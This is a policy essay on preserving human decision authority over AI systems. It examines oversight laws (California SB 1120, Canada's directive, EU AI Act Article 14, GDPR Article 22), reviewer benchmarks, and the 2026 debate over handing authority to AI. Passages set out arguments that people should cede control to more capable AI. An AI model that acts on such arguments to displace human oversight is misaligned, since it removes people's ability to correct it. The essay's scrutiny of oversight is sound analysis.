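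Two people who each score 3 have a total of 2. If one rises to 5 and the other falls to 1, the total drops to about 0.9, although their average score is still 3. This sensitivity to inequality would be useful in an index, because AI could greatly increase the power of a few people while most lose theirs.

The formula would need changes to serve as a national statistic, however, because the total falls as the population grows, even if everyone stays equally powerful. For example, four people who each score 3 have a total of only 1. The formula also requires a model of how the world works and how people behave, and Heitzig and Potham leave large-scale estimation to a later paper.

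A deeper problem is that the formula assumes the AI system will keep behaving as it does now when it calculates each person's chances. Someone who depends entirely on an AI system that does what they ask would get a high score, even if they could achieve almost nothing without it. The formula therefore measures whether people can get what they want, not whether they could take a decision back.

A government could instead build an index from statistics it already collects, such as labour's share of national income. Kulveit and colleagues think people have influence partly because firms and states need their work, which is a reason to watch that figure. But labour's share also changes with trade, taxes and the strength of unions. An average of many such indicators could also hide the loss that matters most. If people score 90 out of 100 for control over each of nine public functions but 10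 for control over the electricity grid, the average is still 82.

AI influence that works through people would also be difficult for any index to detect. Sharma and colleagues expect workers to compete with teams of humans and AI systems before they compete with AI systems alone. If the people in those teams mostly pass on what the AI system suggests, the work may stop reflecting human values while employment figures, signatures and election turnout all look normal.

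## What would a minimum and a best-performance benchmark for human authority look like?

A government can protect human authority by setting standards for one function at a time, such as deciding benefit claims, without first having an index for the whole society. A fixed standard would set a minimum level of human decision authority that anyone operating an AI system must maintain. It could reserve certain decisions for people, require human review of the system's decisions to meet a certain quality, or require an organisation to stay able to do the work without the system. Existing rules contain versions of all three, though most leave it unclear what would count as a breach.

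### Decisions reserved for people

American health insurers can refuse to pay for a treatment they consider medically unnecessary. California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect on 1 January 2025, reserves that judgement for physicians and other licensed health professionals. According to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*, AI tools may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and insurers must base the decision on the patient's own records, not "solely on a group dataset". The law appears to cover reviews before, during and after treatment, according to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*.

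A breach is easy to define here as a single refusal on medical grounds that no clinician decided. An insurer couldn't excuse it by showing that its software is usually right. The ban on AI decisions covers refusals, delays and changes but not approvals. That makes some sense, because an insurer loses money when it wrongly approves a treatment, so it already has a reason to check.

A California Assembly analysis of the bill shows that earlier law already provided for licensed clinicians to make these decisions. The legislature was partly keeping an old rule effective once software could do the clinicians' job, which is how lawmakers can prevent policy drift.

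The law's weak point is that it is much easier to check who made a decision than how they made it. A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, would have trouble showing that they had consulted the patient's records. But the insurer's log would still record a clinician's decision in every case.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) sorts federal systems into four impact levels by how much harm their decisions could do. A system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, where the effects are serious and hard to reverse. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive also covers systems that only assist officers, so departments can't escape it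 by having an officer decide last. A draft revision, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the rule on final decisions and added a requirement to record each time a person overrides the system.

The boundary between Levels II and III therefore matters a great deal. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide dated May 2026, confirms that the required human involvement still rises with the impact level and explains how departments calculate it. Departments answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and a system that scores above 50 percent reaches Level III. They also answer 41 questions about safeguards, and if they earn at least 80 percent of those points, they deduct 15 percent from the risk score.

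Suppose a system scores 95 points for risk, or 56 percent. At that score, a person must make the final decision. With good marks for safeguards, the score falls to about 81 points, or 48 percent, and the system may decide alone. Some credit for safeguards such as audit trails and appeals is reasonable because they reduce harm, but this credit also lets a department replace the human decision with other protections.

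Departments also fill in the questionnaire themselves, and the guide tells them to choose the lowest-scoring answer if they don't know the right one. A department that knows little about its system could therefore face a weaker requirement than one that has studied its system. Departments must publish the results, which helps because outsiders can at least see the answers and object.

### A required quality of review

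*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known rule on the quality of human oversight. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

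A system that provides no way to reverse an output clearly breaches Article 14. Whether there is a breach is much less clear when a reviewer has all the necessary controls but approves everything, because the article sets no minimum catch rate or review time. It requires only measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". That flexibility is understandable in a law that covers everything from exam marking to power grids, but someone has to turn the requirement into a number before an inspector can measure a shortfall.

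Article 14 is more exact about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Suppose each person spots 60 percent of false matches. One person would let 40 percent through, while two working independently would let through 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. If the second person just follows the first, the figure stays at 40 percent, so the confirmations need to be separate. The second check reduces false accusations but also means missing more correct matches. If each person wrongly rejects 10 percent of correct matches, two working independently would reject 19 percent.

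This floor has gaps too. The Act's explanatory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The requirement also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match probably does the most damage in those areas.

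The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The law firm Cooley gives the delays as 16 and 12 months, respectively.

Many older systems will be exempt for longer. Under the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a system already on the market when the rules start must comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If a bank starts using a credit system in 2027 and the system's design never changes significantly, it could apparently stay outside Article 14 indefinitely.

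It is debatable whether the postponement is an eroding standard. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Nobody argued for weaker oversight requirements on the grounds that companies were overseeing AI badly, and the requirements of Article 14 stayed the same. But the regulation also softened a related duty. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. A company could therefore comply even if its staff still understood too little. The stated reason for this change was that the stricter duty did not suit every company and was a burden, especially for smaller ones. This is closer to what Meadows warned about, because lawmakers replaced a required result with a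 required effort after companies found the result hard to achieve.

A measurable floor could require reviewers to catch at least 60 percent of errors planted to test them, but the regulator would have to allow for luck. An office whose true catch rate was exactly 60 percent would score below the floor in about 44 percent of tests with 50 planted errors. To wrongly accuse no more than about one such office in forty, the regulator could act only if reviewers caught 22 or fewer, a rate of 44 percent, so a test this small could prove only a very bad breach. With 500 planted errors, the regulator could act at about 56 percent.

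The choice of 60 percent also needs a justification. One approach starts from the share of wrong decisions that people are willing to tolerate after review. If the AI system is wrong in a share *e* of cases and the tolerable share is *h*, and if reviewers leave correct decisions alone, they must catch at least

1 − *h*/*e*

of the errors. With an error rate of 5 percent and a tolerable rate of 2 percent, the floor is 60 percent. If the system improves and is wrong in only 2.5 percent of cases, the floor drops to 20 percent, and at 2 percent it disappears. A floor based only on outcomes would thus let human review wither as AI got better. Anyone who wants to keep human authority for other reasons has to set the number independently of the system's error rate.

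### The ability to take the work back

Stopping a system is only part of taking back its work. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but a benefits office that stops its system safely still has claims to decide.

Canada's directive goes further in its 2023 version, which requires departments, at higher impact levels, to have recovery strategies and continuity plans in case the system is unavailable. A department would breach this requirement by not having a plan, but it could probably comply by arranging a backup copy of the same software, which would restore the service even if no person could do the work. The 2024 draft left this clause out, though departments might have kept a similar duty under the separate security directive that the clause refers to.

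A stricter minimum would require the office to pass a drill. On a day the regulator chooses, the office turns the system off, and its staff must decide every urgent case by the usual deadline. If they can't, the office is in breach.

The ten reviewers in the office with 2,000 cases a day can decide only 200 of them by hand. If a tenth of the cases are urgent, they can just manage those. If the caseload grows to 3,000 and the urgent share stays the same, the same ten reviewers will fall 100 short. That shortfall would break a rule that staff must be able to cover all urgent cases, but not a rule that only required ten trained reviewers. The rule should also state how long the office must cope, because ordinary cases would pile up in the meantime. At 2,000 cases a day, 9,000 of them would be waiting after five working days.

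This minimum is expensive if the office has to keep enough people to handle every case. Keeping enough for urgent cases costs much less, since many offices employ reviewers anyway. Reviewers could practise by deciding some ordinary cases each week before seeing the system's recommendation.

### A benchmark from four agencies

A best-performance benchmark would be set above the minimum and show what reviewers can achieve. Planted errors provide the counts needed for the method that Kiefe and colleagues used with doctors in Alabama. In the example below, which uses invented figures, four agencies do the same kind of work and test their reviewers with a total of 1,000 planted errors.

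| Agency | Errors planted | Errors caught | Catch rate | Extra catches needed for a 60% floor | Extra catches needed for the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 80 | 80% | 0 | 4 |
| C | 300 | 180 | 60% | 0 | 70 |
| D | 550 | 220 | 40% | 110 | 239 |

The benchmark is the combined catch rate of the best agencies that together cover at least a tenth of the planted errors, here 100. Agency A has only 50, so Agency B is included too. Together they caught 125 of 150, so the benchmark is 83 percent.

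Across all four agencies, reviewers caught 525 of 1,000 planted errors, or 52.5 percent. If that average were the standard, C would appear to be doing well, and D would be only 12.5 points short even though its reviewers miss most errors. D's shortfall looks smaller than it should because D had more than half of the planted errors, so its low catch rate pulls the average down.

D is clearly below the 60 percent floor, so the regulator could forbid it from issuing the system's refusals until it had more or better reviewers. C is exactly on the floor, but with 300 planted errors its true rate could plausibly be from 54 to 65 percent, so it needs another test more than a penalty. The benchmark would carry no penalty, but it would show C that other agencies catch many more errors and give its managers a reason to visit A and B to find out how.

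Making the benchmark compulsory would bring back the ratchet effect and put three of the four agencies in breach, including B, whose results helped to set it. The 83 percent figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 150 planted errors. The plausible range is about 77 to 88 percent, and the top agencies probably had some luck as well as skill.

### Allowing for difficult cases

D's managers might reply that D's planted errors were harder to spot than A's. Suppose 40 of A's 50 planted errors were easy and 10 were hard, while D had 110 easy ones and 440 hard ones. A's reviewers caught 38 of the easy errors and 7 of the hard ones. D's reviewers caught 99 of the easy errors and 121 of the hard ones.

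| Agency | Easy errors caught | Hard errors caught | Rate if half were easy and half hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| D | 90% | 27.5% | 58.75% |

On equal terms, the gap shrinks from 50 points to about 24. D's managers were right that the original comparison was unfair, but their reviewers still do much worse on hard cases. Even this finding is uncertain, because A's result for hard errors is based on only ten of them.

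Somebody also has to decide which errors are hard. If the agencies decide after seeing the results, they will be tempted to call every missed error hard. It would be better for an outside body to write the errors and grade their difficulty in advance, or to give all the agencies the same set. A common set removes most of the need for adjustment, as the federal school test does for American states. But it works only when the agencies do similar work and can keep the test cases secret.

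The case for adjusting the floor is weaker. An applicant with a complicated claim needs a competent review at least as much as anyone else. If D's reviewers can catch only 27.5 percent of hard errors, a lower floor for hard cases would make D compliant without helping those applicants. D could instead give reviewers more time for hard cases, or stop using the system for them. The adjustment belongs in the benchmark, which is meant to compare agencies fairly.

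### When everyone declines together

A benchmark based on peers' current performance falls when all of them get worse. Suppose each of the four agencies catches a fifth fewer errors than before. A then catches 72 percent, B 64, C 48 and D 32. The benchmark drops from 83 to 67 percent, but the ranking doesn't change, and D still achieves 48 percent of the benchmark. Managers who saw only how their agency compared with the best would not notice the decline.

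The floor would reveal the decline, because C would now fall below it as well as D. If every agency lost another fifth, even A would be below 60 percent, and the benchmark, at 53 percent, would be lower than the floor. The benchmark would then measure only how the best of the failing agencies were doing.

The regulator could instead use the best benchmark from any past year, which is closer to what Meadows proposed. The target would then stay at 83 percent while performance fell. But a newer AI system might make fewer obvious mistakes and more subtle ones, so equally skilled reviewers would catch a smaller share of the mistakes.

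Reusing some of the old test cases would help show whether the errors have become harder to spot or the reviewers have got worse. If reviewers still catch 80 percent of the errors in the old cases but only 60 percent in the new ones, the errors have probably become harder. If they also do worse on the old cases, the reviewers have probably declined. A regulator could require evidence that the errors are harder before anyone lowered the reference level, which would help distinguish a legitimate adjustment from erosion. The comparison would work only while the old cases stayed secret and still resembled real ones.

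### Do comparable data exist?

Social media is a large test of whether organisations can report human involvement comparably. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must send a "statement of reasons" to a public database when they restrict content or an account. Each statement records whether the platform used automation to find the content and to make the decision. The largest platforms also publish totals in separate transparency reports, which have had to follow common templates since July 2025.

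Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared eight platforms' transparency reports with the database for the second half of 2025. The database held 630 million statements from these platforms, but the automation labels were hard to believe. X marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation, even though it made practically all of them on the day the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already described the same contradiction for these two platforms, so the common templates did not remove it.

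If the database were used to calculate a benchmark for the share of decisions that involve a person, Facebook would rank first, because none of its 184 million statements has the fully automated label. Facebook accounts for 29 percent of all statements, and the method requires only a tenth, so it alone would set the benchmark, at 100 percent. Every other platform would then have to match that figure, even though Facebook's own report contradicts it.

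Even the number of decisions often differs between the two sources. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative against content that broke their terms.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in its own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |

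For YouTube's advertisements, the database and the report give similar totals, 49 million and 48 million, but very different shares involving automation. Trujillo and colleagues point out that one can't tell the cause from such mismatches alone, since platforms may have made mistakes, counted differently or understood "automated" differently. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) found more basic errors in statements from TikTok, Facebook, Snapchat and LinkedIn, where the platform had apparently acted before anyone published the content.

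Better labels would still show only how often a person took part, not how good the review was. The transparency reports contain some more useful figures, such as the number of human moderators and the results of appeals. They also give accuracy figures, but only for the software. Facebook reports an accuracy of 100 percent after rounding, although its software found only 52 percent of the content it should have. The accuracy figure is presumably so high because most posts break no rules and the software gets credit for leaving them alone.

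Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions of full, partial and no automation, and automatic checks on reports before publication. These changes would make it easier to enforce a rule that reserves decisions for people. A benchmark like the one for the four agencies would also require a regulator to plant the errors, or pay someone independent to do it, because platforms don't have to report how many of their software's mistakes their reviewers catch.

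## Should human authority be held fixed if AI decides better?

Meadows' remedy is easiest to accept when the standard measures something people want for its own sake, such as clean water at a beach. Human review of benefit claims may be only a means to an end, because applicants mainly want a correct and fair decision. If an AI system decides better alone, a rule that people must decide a fixed share of claims preserves human review by making decisions worse. The rule also repeats the mistake Meadows called seeking the wrong goal, since it measures human effort rather than results.

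Such a rule does more harm as AI improves. Suppose an office handles 100,000 claims a year, and the law reserves 30,000 of them, picked at random, for staff who get 10 percent wrong. If the AI system gets 4 percent wrong, the rule causes 1,800 more wrong decisions a year than if the system decided every claim. If the system's error rate falls to 1 percent and the staff's stays the same, the rule causes 2,700 more.

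### People, AI and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination beat both when people were better than AI, but did worse than AI alone when AI was better.

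The first two rows of the table come from one study in that review, which used the same design for both tasks. The third comes from a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, which *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
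| Diagnosing written cases | 74% | 16 points above people alone | 76% |

In nearly all of the 106 experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice. That would explain why the bird-watchers gained from the advice while the review-readers made the result worse.

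*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that these experiments came before the most advanced language models and mostly tested programs that sort things into categories. The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, have since covered generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Again, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, the average result for people with AI would beat about 70 percent of results by people alone, but only 36 percent of results by the better of the two alone.

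The second comparison is less certain because it uses only the 171 results from experiments that also tested AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated review.

AI can also be better than people at predicting outcomes that nobody yet knows. In a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked 346 managers, three trained investors and several AI models to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The best model put 79 percent of pairs of projects in the right order, compared with roughly 60 percent for the best person. Combining human and AI forecasts did not improve on the best model. However, everyone worked from the same written information, whereas a real investor could also meet the founders.

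These comparisons go out of date quickly. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* describes a review of 83 studies in which expert doctors still did much better than earlier models. Published experiments mostly test models that companies have since replaced, so they probably understate how often AI alone now performs better.

A reviewer improves results only by correcting more errors than they introduce. Let *e* again be the AI system's error rate, *c* the share of wrong decisions the reviewer overrides and *f* the share of correct ones. For yes-or-no decisions, review helps only if

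*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a reviewer overrides half of the wrong decisions and 3 percent of the correct ones. If the system makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 500 and introduces 270, so the total falls to 770. If the system improves and makes only 100 errors, the same reviewer corrects 50 and introduces 297, so the total rises to 347. The reviewer introduces more errors than they correct once the system's error rate falls below about 5.7 percent.

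In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. The law in the benefits example would do much less harm, and might even help, if it gave staff the 30,000 claims they are best at judging instead of a random selection. But the researchers warn that this finding is exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

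### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that such rules can do harm even when the algorithm is bad. Green examined 41 laws, bills and official documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that people can't reliably provide it. People follow bad advice, as in the experiments on over-reliance, and often reject good advice. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased the number detained.

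Green's second criticism is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so it is useless if it isn't allowed to change any.

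The rules can also shift blame to the people who use a system. Detroit police arrested a man because of a face-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers could have investigated properly, but they had not chosen the system.

One reply is that better design would make people better overseers. For example, an office could have reviewers record their own decisions before they see the system's. Green accepts that this can help but doubts it can help enough. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and yet they ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Training reduces over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it.

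The evidence on explanations is more mixed than Green suggests. He cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more, while the 2026 analysis links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. Both findings could be true if explanations raise average performance but make the remaining errors more convincing.

Liu and Xu defend human control for a different reason. They argue that somebody has to answer for what an AI system does, and that nobody can say who is responsible if people give up control completely. That is a good reason to want human control, but the Detroit case suggests that a person with only nominal control will take the blame for other people's choices.

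Green criticizes having a person check each decision as an algorithm makes it, but he does not want algorithms to run unsupervised. He proposes that a government agency justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, include evidence that any planned human review works, and wait for public approval before starting. This would give people more authority over whether and how the government uses algorithms.

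### Is authority worth some loss of accuracy?

People can reasonably care who decides as well as whether the decision is right. Castro recounts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared rule by AI to autocracy, which would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, asks where most of humanity is supposed to have consented to such a system.

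This argument from legitimacy supports human authority over laws, goals and the choice to use AI, but it gives less support to having a person decide every case. A computer can work out someone's income tax without any loss of legitimacy, because elected politicians set the rates. The argument is stronger for decisions that no rule can settle in advance, such as whether a child should stay with their family, because someone then has to weigh conflicting aims, which is close to making the rule.

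Accountability also applies mainly to the system as a whole rather than individual cases. It requires a named official who has the power to change or withdraw the system and can lose their job over it. A reviewer can also be accountable for a particular decision, but only if they have enough time and power to make a different one.

A more practical reason to hold human authority fixed is the need to correct shared errors. Suppose 1,000 officers decide 100 claims each and get 5 percent wrong, each for their own reasons. An applicant who asks a second officer will probably get the right answer. An AI system that gets 4 percent of the same claims wrong makes 1,000 fewer mistakes, but it may make the same mistake about every applicant with an irregular income, and will probably repeat it if they ask again. A second AI system might not help, since Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different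 families may make similar errors.

People can find an error like this without deciding every claim. If it affects 4 percent of claims, a random sample of 100 has a 98 percent chance of including an affected claim, though the person checking still has to recognise the error. A sample that size would almost certainly miss an error that affects one claim in 10,000, so the office also needs appeals. Once someone finds the error, engineers may be able to correct it for everybody at once, which is harder with 1,000 officers. This reason supports independent checks and the power to change the system.

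The last reason is that power may be hard to get back. Suppose handing a public function to AI brings a benefit of 1 a year if it goes well and a loss of 10 a year if it goes badly, and the chance of its going badly is one in ten. Over 50 years, the expected benefit is 0.9 × 50, or 45. If people can take the function back after one bad year, the expected loss is only 1. If they can never take it back, the expected loss is 50, which is more than the expected benefit. These numbers are invented to illustrate how an accurate system can still be a poor choice if nobody can reverse the decision to use it.

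This reason supports keeping some staff in practice, but not having a person decide every case.

### The dispute of November 2026

The leaders of AI companies argued about a much larger transfer of authority in November 2026. As Mills summarised it for the news site Axios, Amodei and others reasoned that if AI proves better than people at curing diseases and preventing disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps morally wrong, for people to keep control. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, saying that people should do little or no driving once the figures show that the cars crash less often than human drivers.

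Rival executives objected, though mostly without naming Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have "agency over the future", and later in the month called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". His colleague Dean Ball had already criticised a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI would take over directing society. Elon Musk, more fatalistic, repeated his view that people would become "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence.

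Amodei replied that Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task. He called handing government to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He had a "mixed" view of automating whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought companies might need to limit how independently AI builds its successors, and to slow some uses so people could adapt to losing their jobs. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products.

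Axios stood by its article. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's reply consistent with his public record, but adds that no AI company has a worked-out alternative to handover. By contrast, Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing reasonably suggests support for handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

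Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful. The argument from self-driving cars works because nearly everyone wants fewer crashes. It supports letting the car steer, but it has no bearing on who should set the speed limit or decide whether cars may enter a city centre. Liu and Xu similarly argue that society, not programmers alone, should decide whether a car puts its passengers or pedestrians first in a crash.

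The distinction is harder to apply to some of Amodei's own examples. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems share out resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, and said the principles might derive from human values. This still looks more like governing than like driving a car, because the systems would be making the rules about what people deserve, whereas a system that applies an existing benefit rule is completing a task.

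Delegating many separate tasks to AI can also add up to delegating government. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Voters and ministers would still have the formal right to set goals, but like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss, they would mostly approve what the AI system proposed. To keep real authority over goals, people therefore need enough independent expertise to judge whether the system is pursuing them.

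Some people accept all this and still favour handing authority to AI. Teslo quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people were first convinced that it fully shared their values. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that. If people were wrong, they would have given up the means of correcting the mistake.

### What to fix and what to leave open

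A standard for human authority can reasonably be fixed when the reason for it does not depend on people being more accurate than AI. The table applies this test to the main candidates.

| What the standard covers | Fixed or open to revision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People's power to set and change the system's goals and rules | Fixed | Legitimacy does not depend on accuracy |
| A named official who can withdraw the system | Fixed | Someone must answer for it |
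| The ability to do urgent work without the system | Fixed | Lost skills and staff are hard to replace |
| A route to a person who can reverse a serious decision | Fixed | Appeals reveal errors that samples miss |
| The share of decisions that people make | Open | It measures effort, and its cost grows as AI improves |
| Human review of every case | Open, except where judgement is essential | Review can add more errors than it removes |
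| Review time and the number of cases sampled | Open | The right amount depends on the system and the stakes |

The hardest cases have high stakes but are mainly prediction tasks, such as reading a cancer scan. Liu and Xu would let AI handle low-risk work alone but always give a person the final decision when the risk is high. Green considers how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, and demands stronger evidence when the stakes are higher. Under Green's approach, an algorithm that met this standard could mostly decide alone if the decision needed little discretion.

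The evidence on accuracy favours Green here. If a system reads scans better alone than with a doctor's help, requiring the doctor's approval would lead to more deaths. The hospital would still need doctors who could read scans when the system failed, and patients would still need someone to hear their complaints.

A standard could instead protect the range of goals that people can achieve, which Heitzig and Potham try to measure. Such a standard would not treat human effort as valuable in itself, because a patient who recovers thanks to an accurate machine gains power by their measure. Their formula also limits trade-offs: beyond some point, no gain for one person can make up for another's loss. But because the formula does not account for dependence on AI, it could not replace the standard for working without the system.

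### How does a reasoned revision differ from drift?

If some standards are open to revision, an office could call any lowering of its standards a revision. One useful test is whether the reason for lowering a standard would still hold if people were doing their part well. Suppose a benefits office wants to stop reviewing every refusal because its reviewers catch only one error in five. This is the trap Meadows described, because the office would be lowering its standard in response to poor performance. It should first find out whether reviewers with more time or better tools could catch more errors.

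Now suppose the AI system is wrong in only 10 of 10,000 cases. Even excellent reviewers, who correct nine errors in ten and wrongly change only 1 percent of correct decisions, would fix 9 errors and introduce about 100 new ones. The office would then have a reason to end universal review even if no one had done their job badly. It could move the reviewers to appeals and random checks, where they would probably do more good.

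The test is imperfect because poor performance is sometimes evidence that a task is impossible. If Green is right, training can't make some kinds of review work, and insisting on them would be like requiring every pupil to be proficient by 2014. An office that argues a review can't work should be able to show that it seriously tried to improve it.

Whether the AI system decides better also depends on which people the office compares it with. Suppose staff decided 92 percent of cases correctly before the system arrived, but only 85 percent after several years of relying on it. A system that decides 88 percent correctly looks better than the staff are now, but it is worse than they were before. Meadows' second antidote suggests comparing the system with the best that people have achieved. Otherwise, the loss of skill that AI causes becomes a reason to use more AI.

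How people reach the decision also matters. Green's two stages would make the change deliberate, because the agency must publish its reasons and evidence and then wait for approval. With drift, people may never decide to make the change, and the office eventually changes its rules to match what it already does.

Ball describes something similar on a larger scale. He told an audience at Harvard that people in the industry expect AI to take over because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball works for a competitor of Anthropic, and this is his impression rather than a survey. But if he is right, the industry has not made a reasoned revision, because expecting something is not a reason to want it.

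## How has the rule against fully automated decisions fared since 1978?

In January 1978 France restricted the use of computers in decisions about people, and a later version of that rule now applies throughout the European Union. The rule is a fixed standard for human authority because it applies no matter how accurate the software is. Lawmakers have since rewritten it several times, the EU's highest court has widened it, and a regulator has fined Uber €825 million for breaking it.

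### From French judges to the GDPR

The French data protection law of 6 January 1978 barred public bodies and companies from basing a decision that assesses human behaviour solely on a computer-generated profile of the person. Judges could not base such a decision on a profile even in part. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) adds "solely" to the rule for courts, but the original rule does not contain the word. Under the original wording, a French judge probably could not consult a program like COMPAS, which Wisconsin judges can use.

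In October 1995 an EU directive extended a version of the rule to every member state. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018, and its Article 22 contains the current rule.

| | France, 1978 | EU directive, 1995 | GDPR, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Assessments of behaviour based on a profile | Decisions with legal or significant effects that rest on an evaluation of personal traits, such as creditworthiness | Any decision with legal or similarly significant effects |
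| Exceptions | None | Contracts; decisions authorised by law | Contracts; decisions authorised by law; explicit consent |
| Right to have a person step in | No | Not guaranteed | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions |

The rule covered more at each step, but the exceptions also grew. The directive protected loan applicants in countries that previously had no such rule. French applicants lost some protection in 2004, when France adopted the contract exception, which allowed lenders to automate the decision if they let the applicant comment.

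The directive also called the protection a right, which left it unclear whether people had to claim it. Under the British law of 1998, they generally had to write to an organisation and tell it not to decide by computer alone. Someone who didn't know that a computer would be deciding had no reason to write. The GDPR also calls the protection a right, but regulators read Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects. The article also limits the use of sensitive data, such as health records, in automated decisions, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover.

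In 2017 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, found the education ministry in breach of France's own rule because its software allocated places on oversubscribed university courses without anyone examining the applications. The government replaced the software the next year with a system in which universities assess applicants themselves, although many use software to help rank them. But in June 2018 the French parliament also loosened the rule, allowing public bodies to take fully automated decisions about individuals.

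Under the new law, a public body that automates a decision must tell people that software made it, must not use sensitive data, and must understand the system well enough to explain in detail how it reached the result. French law no longer guarantees that a person will make the first decision, on a benefit claim for example, but a person must still decide any appeal. France's Constitutional Council accepted the law, but ruled that public bodies can't rely solely on software that can revise its own rules unless officials control and validate the changes.

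### Why "solely" is the weak point

The simplest way to avoid Article 22 is to put a person at the end of the process. If that person's involvement counts, the decision is no longer solely automated and the article doesn't apply.

Token human review can leave people worse off than full automation would. Suppose one lender refuses loans by software alone, under the contract exception. Its applicants can contest the decision, give their side and ask for a person to step in. A second lender pays someone to confirm every refusal after a ten-second look. If that look counts as human involvement, the second lender's applicants have none of those rights under Article 22, even though software effectively decided in both cases.

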